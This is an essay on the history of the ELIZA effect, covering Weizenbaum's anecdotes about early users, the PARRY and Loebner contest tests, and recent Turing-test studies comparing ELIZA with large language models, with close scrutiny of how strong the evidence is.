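Sherry Turkle wrote in *The Second Self* (1984) that some users tried to trick ELIZA and expose it as a mere machine. Many more protected it by avoiding questions that they knew would confuse it or make it talk nonsense, because they wanted to maintain the illusion that it could respond to them. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies computational media, wrote in 2008 that long sessions with ELIZA usually turn into play, in which people either try to make the program say ridiculous things or help it stay coherent.

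In the defence that Weizenbaum described, the user finds a reason for a strange reply, perhaps without noticing. Turkle's user instead prevents strange replies by choosing what to type. To do that she needs a fair idea of where the program fails, so she is unlikely to believe that it understands her.

Weizenbaum's instructions strengthen the objection. He had told people to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and never to stop pretending. People who typed as though to a psychiatrist were doing what he had asked, so transcripts of their sessions are poor evidence of what they believed. But the objection can't cover people who needed convincing that the program wasn't human, because they weren't pretending. It also doesn't easily explain someone like Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew that ELIZA was a program but still asked him to leave the room.

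By 2007, Turkle was less sure and thought she might have underestimated the connection, because a machine that appears interested in people pushes what she calls their "Darwinian buttons", cues that mark something as suitable for a relationship. She wrote that the students may not have been pretending to chat with a person and "may just have been happy to talk to a machine".

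## What the first users did

Weizenbaum never ran a controlled experiment on ELIZA's users. In his 1966 paper, he proposed experiments and reported in one sentence of the same paragraph that some subjects had been very hard to convince that ELIZA, with its script at the time, was not human. He didn't say how many subjects this was, how long they had typed, or what he had told them about the machine, so we can't tell from his report how common or persistent the belief was.

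The rest of the evidence from the 1960s consists of anecdotes, transcripts and two research projects, one at a Boston hospital and the other by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. The anecdotes survive because they describe behavior odd enough to retell, so they can show that a reaction happened but not how common it was.

### The "young lady"

The conversation that begins "Men are all alike" might seem to be the best record of an early user. Weizenbaum called her a "young lady" in some places and a "user" or "patient" in others, and an article in the *Harvard Review* in 1965 made her a "distraught young lady". Berry and Ciston (2024) compared the versions of the conversation that appeared between 1965 and 1976 and found that she doesn't type the same things in all of them:

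| Version | Her line about being unhappy | Her next line |
|---|---|---|
| Archive copy, 22 March 1965 | He's right. I am unhappy. | Perhaps I could learn to get along with father. |
| 1965 article and a Project MAC report | he's right. i am unhappy | i need some help, that much is clear |
| 1966 paper and later | It's true. I am unhappy. | I need some help, that much seems certain. |

The archive copy doesn't mention her mother. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations, and they have discussed whether the woman was a composite or even a running joke at MIT.

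In the most famous conversation with ELIZA, the program's replies are genuine, whoever wrote the woman's side. But nobody can tell which of her sentences a real person typed, so the conversation is poor evidence of what anybody thought or felt while using the program.

### The secretary, told twice

Later writers often confuse the young lady with Weizenbaum's secretary, who is the subject of the best-known story about ELIZA. He published it twice, first in his 1967 paper and then in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The two accounts agree that she knew ELIZA was a program and that she soon asked him to leave the room. They differ in several details:

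| | 1967 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| What she knew | "Of course" she knew it was a machine | She "surely" knew, having watched him work on it for many months |
| How it began | She asked permission to talk with the system | She started conversing with it |
| What he was doing | Watching her type | He doesn't say |
| Her request | "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" | She asked him to leave, in reported speech |
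| What he used the story to show | The program keeps up the illusion of understanding | People quickly became emotionally involved with the computer |

The important change is in the last row. In 1967 Weizenbaum told the anecdote as a compliment to the program, though he immediately went on to complain that creating the illusion meant hiding ELIZA's misunderstandings. By 1976 he was telling it as a warning about people. Nothing in the story itself had changed to justify this, and the later account leaves out that he had been watching her type.

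Later writers have added to Weizenbaum's story about his secretary. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, she "insisted" that he leave. *To chat or bot to chat*, an article on the ethics of chatbots in mental health, describes her as an assistant who began disclosing personal matters and formed a superficial relationship with ELIZA. In *Machine Down*, Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) write that "some of his office workers" sought time alone with the program. Weizenbaum mentions only one secretary in either of his accounts, and he never reports what she typed.

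### Why she might have wanted him to leave

The detail that dropped out after 1967 suggests that she wanted privacy because her employer was reading what she wrote. The typewriter put every line on paper in front of them both. If he had given her the instructions he gave other first-time users, she was also supposed to describe a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist. Most people would find that awkward with their boss looking on, even if they had made the problem up. The usual reading, that she had begun to confide in ELIZA and wanted to continue in private as a patient would with a therapist, may also be right. But people can want privacy without feeling understood, as they do when they write in a diary.

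Eisenmann and colleagues also mention a suggestion by the sociologist Michael Lynch that part of ELIZA's appeal may have been the privacy of talking to a machine. Only institutions and rules keep what a patient tells a therapist confidential, whereas a user of ELIZA could feel that nobody was listening. On this reading, Weizenbaum's secretary wanted him out of the room because he was the only other person there, and she was drawn to ELIZA because she knew it was a program.

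Her request fits all of these equally well. It shows that she minded his presence, but it is very little evidence of what she thought of ELIZA. Her transcript would help, and her own account of the afternoon would help more, but Weizenbaum published neither. The anecdote is therefore weaker evidence than he claimed in 1967, when he concluded that it showed the program's success in maintaining an illusion of understanding.

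A second, less often repeated story in the 1976 book better supports the view that users talked intimately with ELIZA. Weizenbaum once suggested setting up the system so he could read all the conversations people had held with it, perhaps overnight. People promptly accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. He took this as clear evidence that they were talking to the computer as if it were a person they could usefully confide in.

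This story involves several people, who were apparently protecting things they had already typed, so Weizenbaum's secretary was probably not the only early user to type personal material. The second half of his inference is weaker. The users objected to Weizenbaum reading their conversations, as people would if a colleague proposed to read their diaries overnight, and that objection has no bearing on whether ELIZA had understood them.

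### The search for her name

In *Weizenbaum's secretary*, McCarty (March 2023) asked readers of Humanist, an email discussion group for the digital humanities, whether anybody knew who the secretary was. He thought what she did was highly significant and wanted to name her in print, but none of the citations he had seen gave her name.

Berry, Ciston and the other researchers who study Weizenbaum's papers had been looking for the secretary since 2021. They knew the names of the men who worked on Project MAC, and often their faces, from photographs of them posing beside the hardware. For the secretary, they had only lists of administrative and support staff by initials and surname. In their March 2024 post, Berry and Ciston printed the lists for the four academic years from 1963 to 1967 and marked three people who had stayed for most or all of the time Weizenbaum was developing ELIZA.

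Somebody who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s also told them that his secretary had introduced the visitor to ELIZA at MIT, that she was the original "young lady", and that Weizenbaum had joked about her use of the program. This would make the two women one person. But the account is a memory of a conversation that took place some twenty years after the event, and Weizenbaum's secretary in the 1980s may not have been his secretary in 1965.

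In August 2024 the researchers added that they now believed they knew her name "with a high degree of certainty". They hadn't published it because they were still debating how to name and acknowledge her. Identifying her would confirm that she existed, which they had once doubted, but it wouldn't by itself explain why she wanted the room to herself.

### Three reactions that startled Weizenbaum

Weizenbaum gave the secretary's story in 1976 as part of a list. He wrote that three reactions to ELIZA had surprised him:

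1. A number of practising psychiatrists (he called them "instant converts" in his interview with McCorduck) believed that DOCTOR could grow into a nearly automatic form of psychotherapy.
2. People who talked with DOCTOR quickly became emotionally involved with the computer and treated it as human.
3. Many people came to believe that ELIZA had demonstrated a general solution to the problem of getting computers to understand natural language.

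Only the second describes what users did at the typewriter. The other two are opinions about what ELIZA meant for psychiatry and for computing, which someone could form just by reading about the program.

The third must have been especially galling, because Weizenbaum had argued the opposite in print. In 1967 he wrote that nobody could yet build a program that understood natural language "in the most general sense". He thought that even people never understand each other completely, since that would require sharing a whole life's experience, and that they understand each other only well enough for some purpose. He thought a program could still be useful within a narrow context, such as working out the areas of circles and spheres. He doesn't name anybody who drew the wrong conclusion, so it is hard to judge how far the belief had spread.

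Weizenbaum illustrated the second reaction with the secretary, the quarrel over spying, and a comparison with programmers. He had long known that many programmers form strong emotional ties to their computers, often after only short exposure. But he wrote that he hadn't realized very short exposure to a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

"Delusional" is a strong word for what Weizenbaum describes. A delusion is a false belief, and he says his secretary surely knew that ELIZA was only a program. She may have felt something that the facts didn't warrant, but his story doesn't show that she believed anything false. *Beyond humanism*, an article on relations between people and chatbots, makes a similar objection to the tradition of explaining the ELIZA effect as deception or delusion. Most companion and mental health chatbots are advertised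 as artificial, and people who know this still form relationships with them. The word better suits the people who were hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human, because they did hold a false belief, though Weizenbaum had reported that belief calmly in 1966.

### The executive who wanted the computer

One early user certainly mistook a version of ELIZA for a person. He was a vice-president of BBN, the research company where Bernie Cosell worked, and he thought he was talking to Daniel Bobrow, who had written STUDENT and had moved from MIT to run BBN's work on AI. Bobrow told the story in 1968 in *A Turing Test Passed*, a short piece in a newsletter for AI researchers.

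The executive wanted to use the computer for a customer demonstration. He found a terminal with the program running, assumed that Bobrow was at the other end, and typed his request. The program turned his remarks into questions, as DOCTOR does, and he thought Bobrow was being difficult. Eventually he typed a message telling Bobrow to telephone him, but he left off the full stop. The program needed a full stop to mark the end of a message, so it printed nothing.

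This made him angrier, so he rang Bobrow at home and demanded to know why Bobrow was being so snotty. Bobrow had no idea what he meant. When the executive read the exchange aloud, Bobrow could only laugh, and it took some time to persuade the executive that he had been arguing with a computer.

The program was almost certainly Cosell's Lisp version, not Weizenbaum's. *Eliza Clones* reprints Cosell's recollections that he joined BBN in the autumn of 1965 and saw Weizenbaum's article in what he thinks was the first issue of the journal he received. A paper tape of his program survives from 1966. In an interview that Shrager quotes, Cosell also remembered that "playing with it was an all-BBN project", so an executive could easily have come across it. Weizenbaum's original ran on MIT's machine. The difference isn't very important here, since Cosell had followed the published rules and script,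 but the incident is not evidence about Weizenbaum's users.

Despite Bobrow's title, the executive hadn't given the program a Turing test. A judge in that test knows that one of the partners may be a machine and asks questions designed to expose it, whereas the executive had no reason to suspect a machine. He expected Bobrow, and a few evasive replies didn't change his mind, especially since he could blame them on Bobrow's manners.

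Unlike the secretary, who knew that ELIZA was a program and may have felt understood by it, he was sure that he was talking to a person and did not feel understood at all. His story is thin, but it shows that a person can mistake a program for a human without feeling understood by it.

### The psychiatrists at Massachusetts General Hospital

While developing ELIZA, Weizenbaum met Gardner Quarton, a professor of psychiatry at Harvard Medical School who worked at Massachusetts General Hospital and took an interest in the program. Other psychiatrists were urging Weizenbaum to turn ELIZA into a treatment, but the hospital group was cautious about using it on patients. Weizenbaum later said in the McCorduck interview, which Berry and Ciston quote, that the group had helped him "guard against the other guys".

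Quarton and his colleagues Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch wanted to use ELIZA as a laboratory instrument. In 1967 they published two papers in the *Journal of Psychiatric Research* under the title *Man-machine natural language exchanges based on selected features of unrestricted input*. The subtitles describe the time-shared computer as a research tool for studying "dyadic communication", or communication between two parties.

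When two people talk, each adjusts to the other, so a researcher who sees one of them become guarded or talkative can't easily tell which of them caused the change. If a program replaces one of them, its side of the conversation follows fixed rules. The researcher can then keep the rules and change the people, or keep the same sort of people and change one rule. Shrager quotes the group as valuing ELIZA because it "allows the stabilization of one party" and so lets researchers test hypotheses systematically.

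However, the method holds only ELIZA's rules constant. The program's replies still depend on what each subject types, so two subjects who start differently will soon read different replies.

They ran Weizenbaum's own MAD-SLIP program with a different script, called YapYap. In a sample from the second paper, the subject reports having been very depressed, and the program displays a request to hear more about "these feelings". The subject types that the feelings usually start on the way to work, or at least when it is time to go, and the program responds with a request to elaborate a little.

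Neither of these replies repeats any of the subject's nouns or verbs. DOCTOR would have repeated the word "depressed". YapYap's replies in this sample are closer to what an interviewer says to keep somebody talking, and they would suit many other complaints. The phrase "these feelings" is the only sign that the program detected the topic of the sentence.

Quarton, McGuire and Lorch wrote that when machines like ELIZA conversed plausibly, people often argued over the computer's "alleged intelligence". They worried that these arguments would distract from what the machine could contribute to the study of communication. They saw each program as a simplified model of communication between two parties, useful for building and testing theories whether or not anyone considered it intelligent.

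Their work is better evidence than anecdotes like the one about the "young lady" in one respect, because outsiders can check the transcripts. Researchers have found conversations between the hospital's subjects and ELIZA in Garfinkel's archive, along with the YapYap script. Shrager reports that running the script on the subjects' inputs reproduced the original conversations exactly, so the transcripts are records of what the subjects typed and what the program replied.

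What people typed is still only indirect evidence of what they believed. A subject who writes about feeling depressed at work may think a doctor is answering, or may know it is a program and be cooperating with the experiment, and the transcript would look the same either way. To measure belief, the experimenters would have to ask the subjects, and the answers would depend heavily on what the experimenters had told them beforehand about who or what was replying. People also expect to talk about their feelings in a psychiatric laboratory, so the setting may account for some of what they confided.

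### Garfinkel tries to break it

Those transcripts were in Garfinkel's papers because he had worked with the hospital group. He had been running experiments with random yes-or-no answers since 1946, and he saw ELIZA as a more elaborate version of the same setup. He never published his research on ELIZA, but Eisenmann and colleagues reconstructed it from printouts, scripts, letters, grant proposals and tape recordings in his archive in Newburyport, Massachusetts.

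Garfinkel became interested in ELIZA before he had access to it. In 1966 he applied for Air Force funding, with the sociologist Harvey Sacks as co-investigator. He pointed out that the only standard of success for programs like ELIZA seemed to be whether the user found the exchange reasonable or believable. Researchers could make use of this because they knew exactly which rules the machine followed, so anything else that made the conversation seem sensible had to come from the user.

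He also listed conditions that an experimenter could vary, including the instructions to the user, whether the user believed the partner was human or a machine, and whether the replies appeared one at a time or as a growing printed record. These overlap with the experiments Weizenbaum proposed in the same year. Neither man ran the experiments, which could have settled much of what is still disputed.

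Garfinkel spent 1967 and 1968 at Harvard, where he recorded several discussions with Quarton, McGuire and Lorch. In March 1968 he told them that ELIZA provided only half of an exchange, and that you couldn't understand what it was doing "until you get the other violinist". Weizenbaum thought that publishing the rules had removed the mystery. Garfinkel thought the mystery had never been in the rules, because they operate on any text in the same way, whether or not anybody is there to make sense of the result.

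Back at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Garfinkel used a different program, LYRIC ("Language for Your Remote Instruction by Computer"), which Leonard and Gloria Silvern had developed in 1966 to teach physics and mathematics. Garfinkel's student William Korn adapted scripts for it that resembled DOCTOR. The archive holds fifteen runs from early 1969.

The two men were mostly trying to cause trouble. Garfinkel thought that people notice the rules of ordinary conversation only when something breaks them, so he wanted to see where an exchange with a machine would fail. In one run he typed almost nothing but hesitation:

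- When he entered "Uh" and a row of dots, the program asked him to elaborate.
- When he entered "Well" and more dots, it printed I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY. TELL ME MORE.
- When he explained that he was trying to think, it asked what he thought about it, and asked the same thing again after his next line.
- After he had typed that he knew what he wanted to say, followed by another long pause, it printed MY OPINION ISN'T IMPORTANT, and then MACHINE DOWN.

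When someone says "uh" in conversation, they are asking for a moment to think, and the other person waits. LYRIC couldn't wait, so once Garfinkel pressed the key, it had to treat his hesitation as a complete remark and answer it. Several other runs also ended with MACHINE DOWN, which seems to mean that the program had crashed or shut itself down. In another, Korn typed the words of the Beatles' "Happiness Is a Warm Gun" until the program printed an apology and a message that it had to return control to its supervisor.

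Korn's script GABBER answered sentences containing "my" with "Your what?", which Korn thought would be funny if somebody had just typed that he was having problems with his mother. Two of his other scripts, PERM01 and PERM02, randomized the program's operation and replies so that nobody could predict them from GABBER's. Garfinkel and Korn also fed their scripts DOCTOR's evasive phrases in place of a patient's remarks.

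Eisenmann and colleagues argue that people achieve the ELIZA effect together with the machine by using ordinary social skills, and that Weizenbaum was wrong to treat it as a misconception. Users who had to do extra work to make sense of the replies became more invested in the conversation and more satisfied with it, and Garfinkel considered the meaning they arrived at real.

The LYRIC runs are weak support for the claim about satisfaction. In the runs that Eisenmann and colleagues describe, the user is Garfinkel or Korn, who knew the program, had helped to write its scripts, and wanted it to fail. The runs can show where a program of this kind breaks down, but not what a newcomer would have felt or whether extra work made anybody happier. That part of the argument comes from the yes-or-no experiments, in which the subjects thought a human was answering.

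An experimenter could have used Korn's scripts for a proper test by giving some newcomers GABBER and others a randomized version, telling all of them that they were talking to a machine, and asking afterwards how satisfied they were. The runs probably stopped because the next grant application failed.

Users could make real sense of an exchange with ELIZA and still have misconceptions about what the program would do next. A user who reads "I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY" and expects the program to use what she has told it is mistaken, however skilfully she interpreted the exchange.

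In February 1969, Garfinkel wrote a note on one of the printouts that helps in reading all the early transcripts. He distinguished "docile texts", finished records that a researcher can study at leisure, from the same words as the user first sees them at the keyboard. Someone reading the printout can look ahead, see the replies repeating and conclude that the user was foolish to keep typing. The user had to decide what to type next after seeing only the lines so far. Eisenmann and colleagues think that Weizenbaum mistook the finished text for evidence of delusion. Weizenbaum's main example doesn't easily fit this explanation, because he was in the room watching his secretary type and never published any of what she wrote.

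## Later tests with PARRY, contest chatbots and ELIZA itself

Weizenbaum and Garfinkel each designed experiments on what people believe about a conversation program, but neither ran them. Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist whom Weizenbaum had thanked in his SLIP paper, ran some with his own program. He had earlier worked on a computer therapist, and in 1971 his group at Stanford reported on PARRY, a simulated patient that psychiatrists could interview by teletype.

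### PARRY's fear, anger and mistrust

PARRY played a paranoid man in a psychiatric hospital. Its replies depended partly on three numbers, labelled fear, anger and mistrust, which rose and fell during the interview. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, describe how the program handled each input:

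1. It looked for word patterns that it could class as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Malevolence could mean mental harm, as in "You belong in a hospital", or a physical threat, as in "Does the Mafia know you are here?"
2. Mental harm raised anger and a physical threat raised fear. The program calculated mistrust from the other two, so it rose with either. After a benevolent or neutral input, the numbers fell.
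3. It chose a ready-made reply from one of several lists. The choice of list depended on the input, the topics so far and the three numbers. If the interviewer had caused mental harm and anger was high, for example, the reply might be "Do you know what you are doing?"

PARRY could answer the same question calmly at the start and with hostility after a few insults. ELIZA goes through its replies in the same order however the user behaves. Colby also gave PARRY things to talk about, such as a racetrack and the crooked gambling there, whereas DOCTOR has to get nearly all its subject matter from the user.

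PARRY was not much better than ELIZA at English. If it recognized nothing in the input, it printed a request for clarification, another line on its current topic or a line on a new one. PARRY and a copy of ELIZA exchanged messages over the ARPANET in 1972. History of Information reprints part of one exchange from Colby's obituary in the *New York Times*. PARRY printed that ELIZA had a one-track mind, ELIZA returned a question about what made it think so, and PARRY responded with reminiscences about going to the track.

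### Psychiatrists as judges

In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) first tested PARRY without telling the judges that a program was involved. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real paranoid patient and PARRY, and rated how paranoid each reply was on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then sent transcripts to 105 other psychiatrists, and 33 returned their ratings.

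PARRY had a strong version, in which the patient had delusions about the Mafia and the three numbers rose faster, and a weak version, in which he was only suspicious. Of the 17 judges who saw the strong version, 11 rated it more paranoid than the real patient and 2 rated it less so. Of the 24 who saw the weak version, 4 rated it more paranoid and 18 less. Judges also rated interviews with patients who weren't paranoid, and nearly all of those ratings were zero, so they weren't calling just anyone on a teletype paranoid.

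The interviewers also recorded their reasons on tape. One psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed the non sequitur and suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. Weizenbaum had described ELIZA's users making this kind of excuse for the program. Three clinicians who tried earlier versions of PARRY had instead diagnosed brain damage to explain its irrelevant replies.

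In 1972 Colby and Hilf asked the more famous question. They sent pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists and 100 members of a computing society, and asked which was which:

| Judges | Replied | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 41 | 21 (51%) | 20 |
| Computer scientists | 67 | 32 (48%) | 35 |

Popular accounts often misreport this result. The computer scientists scored 48%, but History of Information, for example, attributes that score to the 33 psychiatrists who had rated paranoia in the earlier test.

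Both groups did about as well as chance. This is weaker evidence for PARRY than it sounds. With only 41 psychiatrists, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 66%, so psychiatrists in general might be right nearly two-thirds of the time. The judges couldn't ask questions, and the interviewers, who didn't know a program was involved, hadn't asked any designed to expose one. A score near 50% can also mean that the transcripts were too short to judge by. To rule that out, Colby and Hilf would have needed to show that the judges could spot an obviously bad program.

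The choice of patient also helped PARRY. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, uses the term "PARRY's finesse" for having a program play someone who is expected to be evasive and irrelevant, so that its failures count in its favour. Weizenbaum had parodied the test in 1974 by announcing a model of infantile autism, a typewriter with no computer attached, which responded as he said such a patient does, "not at all". Judges comparing its blank transcript with a silent patient's would also have scored 50%.

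The parody is a good objection to the 1972 test but a weaker one to the 1971 test. An unplugged typewriter has no strong and weak versions, whereas PARRY's ratings changed in the direction Colby intended when he changed its settings. That is some evidence that he had captured what psychiatrists look for when they diagnose paranoia, but not that PARRY could pass for human under questioning. Colby and Hilf said it would fail if expert judges did the interviewing.

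### The Loebner contest

On 8 November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston hosted what the organizers billed as the first real Turing test, in which judges did get to ask the questions. Hugh Loebner, who dealt in theatre equipment, sponsored it, and the psychologist Robert Epstein organized it. Weizenbaum sat on the prize committee, and Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, was one of the referees.

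The committee knew that no program of the time could pass an unrestricted test, so it limited each conversation to one topic and required the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special knowledge of computers. Because of equipment trouble on the day, the ten judges had six programs and only two people to talk to, with about seven minutes for each conversation.

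Each judge ranked the eight from least to most human and drew a line between the computers and the people. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", won, and five of the ten judges put it on the human side of the line. Across the six programs, the judges took a computer for a person 8 times out of 60. Colby's entry, which discussed relationship problems, accounted for two of these. The judges also mistook one of the humans, a woman answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, in one case because the judge thought nobody could know that much about Shakespeare.

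Shieber found ELIZA's tricks throughout the transcripts. When a judge complained that Weintraub's program was making things difficult and added "aren't you?", the program's reply included a question ending "make this difficult for you aren't i?" The same fault makes DOCTOR print ANGRY WITH I. A reporter noted that Weizenbaum was "disturbed" by how easily the programs fooled people. But some of the judges were disappointed, because they had tried ELIZA during their job interviews and it had raised their expectations.

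Shieber argued that the contest had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful result, and that it came too early for the technology. His best example came from asking Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. The rules forbade both. Weintraub's topic, "whimsical conversation", was more a style than a topic, and it excused every non sequitur. Shieber thought this was an elegant use of a loophole and that Weintraub deserved to win.

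He also blamed the scoring. The organizers had told the judges that at least two of the eight were human, so a judge who was sure of only one still had to classify another as human. Epstein replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases, and that three of the five judges who mistook Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above at least one real human. Loebner defended the contest as a measure of the state of the art, according to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016).

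The complaint about scoring doesn't account for every mistake, since by Epstein's figures at least six were unforced. But the organizers had banned the questions most likely to expose a program like this one, so the contest measured how well programs did under easy questioning. Loebner's defence fails for the same reason. Epstein said after the event that there had been little progress since ELIZA, but the contest only shows that ELIZA's methods were enough to win under those rules.

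The organizers later dropped the restriction on topics. *Human-Computer Conversation*, an article from the period, reports that the winning program in 1998 claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island, another persona that gave a program an excuse for not knowing much.

A.L.I.C.E., which Richard Wallace began in 1995, won Loebner's annual prize in 2000, 2001 and 2004. It used ELIZA's method on a much larger scale. Wallace wrote the rules in AIML, a markup language in which each entry pairs a pattern for the user's input with a template for the reply. An entry can also rewrite the input and pass it to another entry, much as PRE and a link do in an ELIZA script. A.L.I.C.E. had tens of thousands of entries, compared with a little over 60 in DOCTOR, so it used stock remarks less often. No program ever won the grand prize, and the contest ended in 2020.

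### ELIZA in modern Turing tests

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, tested whether people could tell humans from language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. They included ELIZA to check that the judges could recognize a bad program, the kind of check that Colby's test lacked. If the judges couldn't, their poor score on the language models would mean little. Jones and Bergen used a modern copy of ELIZA, written in the programming language Python, with the DOCTOR script.

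In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), volunteers on a public website exchanged messages with one partner for up to five minutes, then judged whether it was a human or an AI. Jones and Bergen (2024) repeated this in a more controlled experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, randomly assigning 500 paid participants to partners. They then used Turing's three-player version, in which the judge talks to a person and a program at the same time and has to pick the human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported those results, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a study with 15-minute games.

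This is how often judges took each partner for the human:

| Test | ELIZA | Language models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, public website, one partner | 22% | GPT-3.5: 20%; GPT-4: 49.7% (best instructions for each) | 66% |
| 2024, paid participants, one partner | 22% | GPT-3.5: 50%; GPT-4: 54% | 67% |
| Three players, 5 minutes | 23% | GPT-4o: 21%; GPT-4.5: 36%, or 73% with a persona | 77% against ELIZA |
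| Three players, 15 minutes | 17% | LLaMA 3.1: 56%; GPT-5: 59% (both with a persona) | 83% against ELIZA |

The "persona" was a set of instructions to write like a shy young person who used slang. Without it, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. In 2023, ELIZA scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 did with the best instructions Jones and Bergen had for it. People had learned what a language model sounds like, and ELIZA was neither wordy nor eager to help, so its scores were a poor measure of its command of English. Some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI.

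Judges in the three-player games gave similar reasons for picking ELIZA as the human. One wrote that "they were sarcastic", and another, "I don't think AI would be so rude". A therapist can answer a question with another question, but a stranger who does so in a chat seems difficult. The judges mistook ELIZA for a rude person, as did the BBN executive in the 1960s who thought Bobrow was being snotty. They are unlikely to have felt understood, even though they believed they were talking to a human.

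Most judges recognized ELIZA as a machine. In the 2024 test they mainly cited its unnatural replies and its failure to keep track of context. These faults also show in transcripts. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports that when other people and two language models judged 500 conversations from the 2023 test, ELIZA again scored low with all of them.

Even 23% may overstate how many judges thought ELIZA seemed human. In a three-player game, a judge who has no idea must still choose, and will be wrong half the time. If a share *g* of the judges guess and the rest are always right, then

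*ELIZA's score = g ÷ 2*

A score of 23% could therefore come from 46% of judges guessing, even if none found ELIZA the more human of the two. The reasons quoted above show that some judges had positive reasons for choosing ELIZA, so guessing doesn't explain the whole score, but it probably explains part of it.

More time seems to help judges recognize ELIZA. Paid participants picked ELIZA as the human in 27% of the five-minute games (undergraduates did so in 18%) and in 17% of the 15-minute games. Within the five-minute study, however, judges made more mistakes about ELIZA in the longer games. Judges could stop at any time, so this may only mean that those who recognized ELIZA stopped early.

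The figures for language models depend heavily on the test's design. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one of their participants mistook the language model for the human. They didn't test ELIZA, but a stricter test would presumably lower its score too.

### Are people polite to computers?

A Turing test measures what people believe, but Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford studied how people behave when they know they are using a machine. Their theory, "computers are social actors", holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers, whatever they believe about them. If this is right, the secretary's request for privacy need not reflect any belief about ELIZA.

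Their best-known experiment, from 1994, tested politeness. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly to his face than when somebody else asks. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes how Nass's group looked for the same thing with a computer:

1. A computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture and then set a test of 12 questions.
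2. It marked the test and praised its own teaching. It never called itself "I" or used language that suggested feelings.
3. The student rated the computer's performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room.

Students who answered on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, and those who answered on the other one gave it 4.5. Ratings given on the same computer also varied less, which Nass's group took as a sign that students were telling white lies. *Talking body* summarizes other experiments in which Nass and his colleagues found that people thought better of a computer labelled as their teammate, liked computers that flattered them, and applied gender stereotypes to computers.

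The politeness result came from only ten students in each group. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts, and the average rating was 5.7 on both computers. Ratings given on the same machine didn't vary less, either. Her study was large enough to have a good chance of finding a medium-sized effect, and the original effect was much larger.

Heyselaar thinks the original effect was real but wore off as computers became familiar. She points to a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable and believable each time. Her explanation would also fit ELIZA, whose first users had never seen a computer hold a conversation. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts her explanation and expects the effect to persist with chatbots while they are new.

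But the effect may never have been as large as ten students per group made it seem, which would explain her data equally well. Nobody can now repeat the experiment on people from 1994. Heyselaar also mentions that her participants may have assumed the two computers were connected, in which case they might have been polite on both. Either way, the failed replication weakens the claim that people respond socially to any computer, regardless of experience. It has less bearing on ELIZA, which at least replied to what people typed.

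### Telling people that a chatbot cares

In 1966 Weizenbaum wondered how much the instructions given to subjects affect their beliefs about the program. Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. MIT News describes their program as a conversational agent for mental health support. Before the conversation, the researchers told some people that the program had caring motives, others that it was manipulative, and others that it had no motives. This description was the only difference between the groups.

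People who thought the program cared about them also found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. Half of the participants talked to ELIZA and the other half to GPT-3, an early large language model. According to AFP (2023), the effect was much stronger with GPT-3, but people who had heard good things about ELIZA still generally considered it trustworthy.

The comparison has a weakness, because the researchers controlled what people were told but not whether they believed it. People who believed that a program cared about them may already have been more trusting, and so would have rated it higher whatever they were told. The difference between the two programs is easier to interpret. GPT-3 could respond to the details of someone's problem in a way that fitted the description of it as caring. ELIZA soon prints something that doesn't fit, and the user then has to excuse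 it or stop believing the program cares.

Some of what ELIZA's first users felt probably came from how Weizenbaum introduced the program. He told them to imagine that they were talking to a psychiatrist, which gave them a strong hint about what motives to attribute to it.

### How strong the effect is

People mistake ELIZA for a human in about one short conversation in five, and some of those mistakes are guesses. That rate is high for a program that works by rearranging sentences, but it is far from the general delusion that Weizenbaum's later account suggests.

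ELIZA might have passed as human more often in the 1960s. Unlike the BBN executive, Jones and Bergen's judges were looking for a machine. They also mostly made small talk, which DOCTOR handles badly, and nobody had asked them to bring a problem. But a few judged ELIZA human only because it didn't sound like a modern chatbot, which couldn't have happened in 1966.

Researchers still don't know how often people feel understood by ELIZA. The prior-belief experiment comes closest to measuring this, but a person can rate a program as trustworthy or even empathetic without feeling that it has grasped what he said. An experimenter could measure that feeling by giving ordinary and randomized scripts, like the ones Korn wrote for Garfinkel, to two groups of people who have something on their minds and know they are typing to a program, then asking whether they felt understood. If both groups felt equally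 well understood, ELIZA's rules would have contributed nothing to the feeling.

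## How far the comparison with today's language models holds

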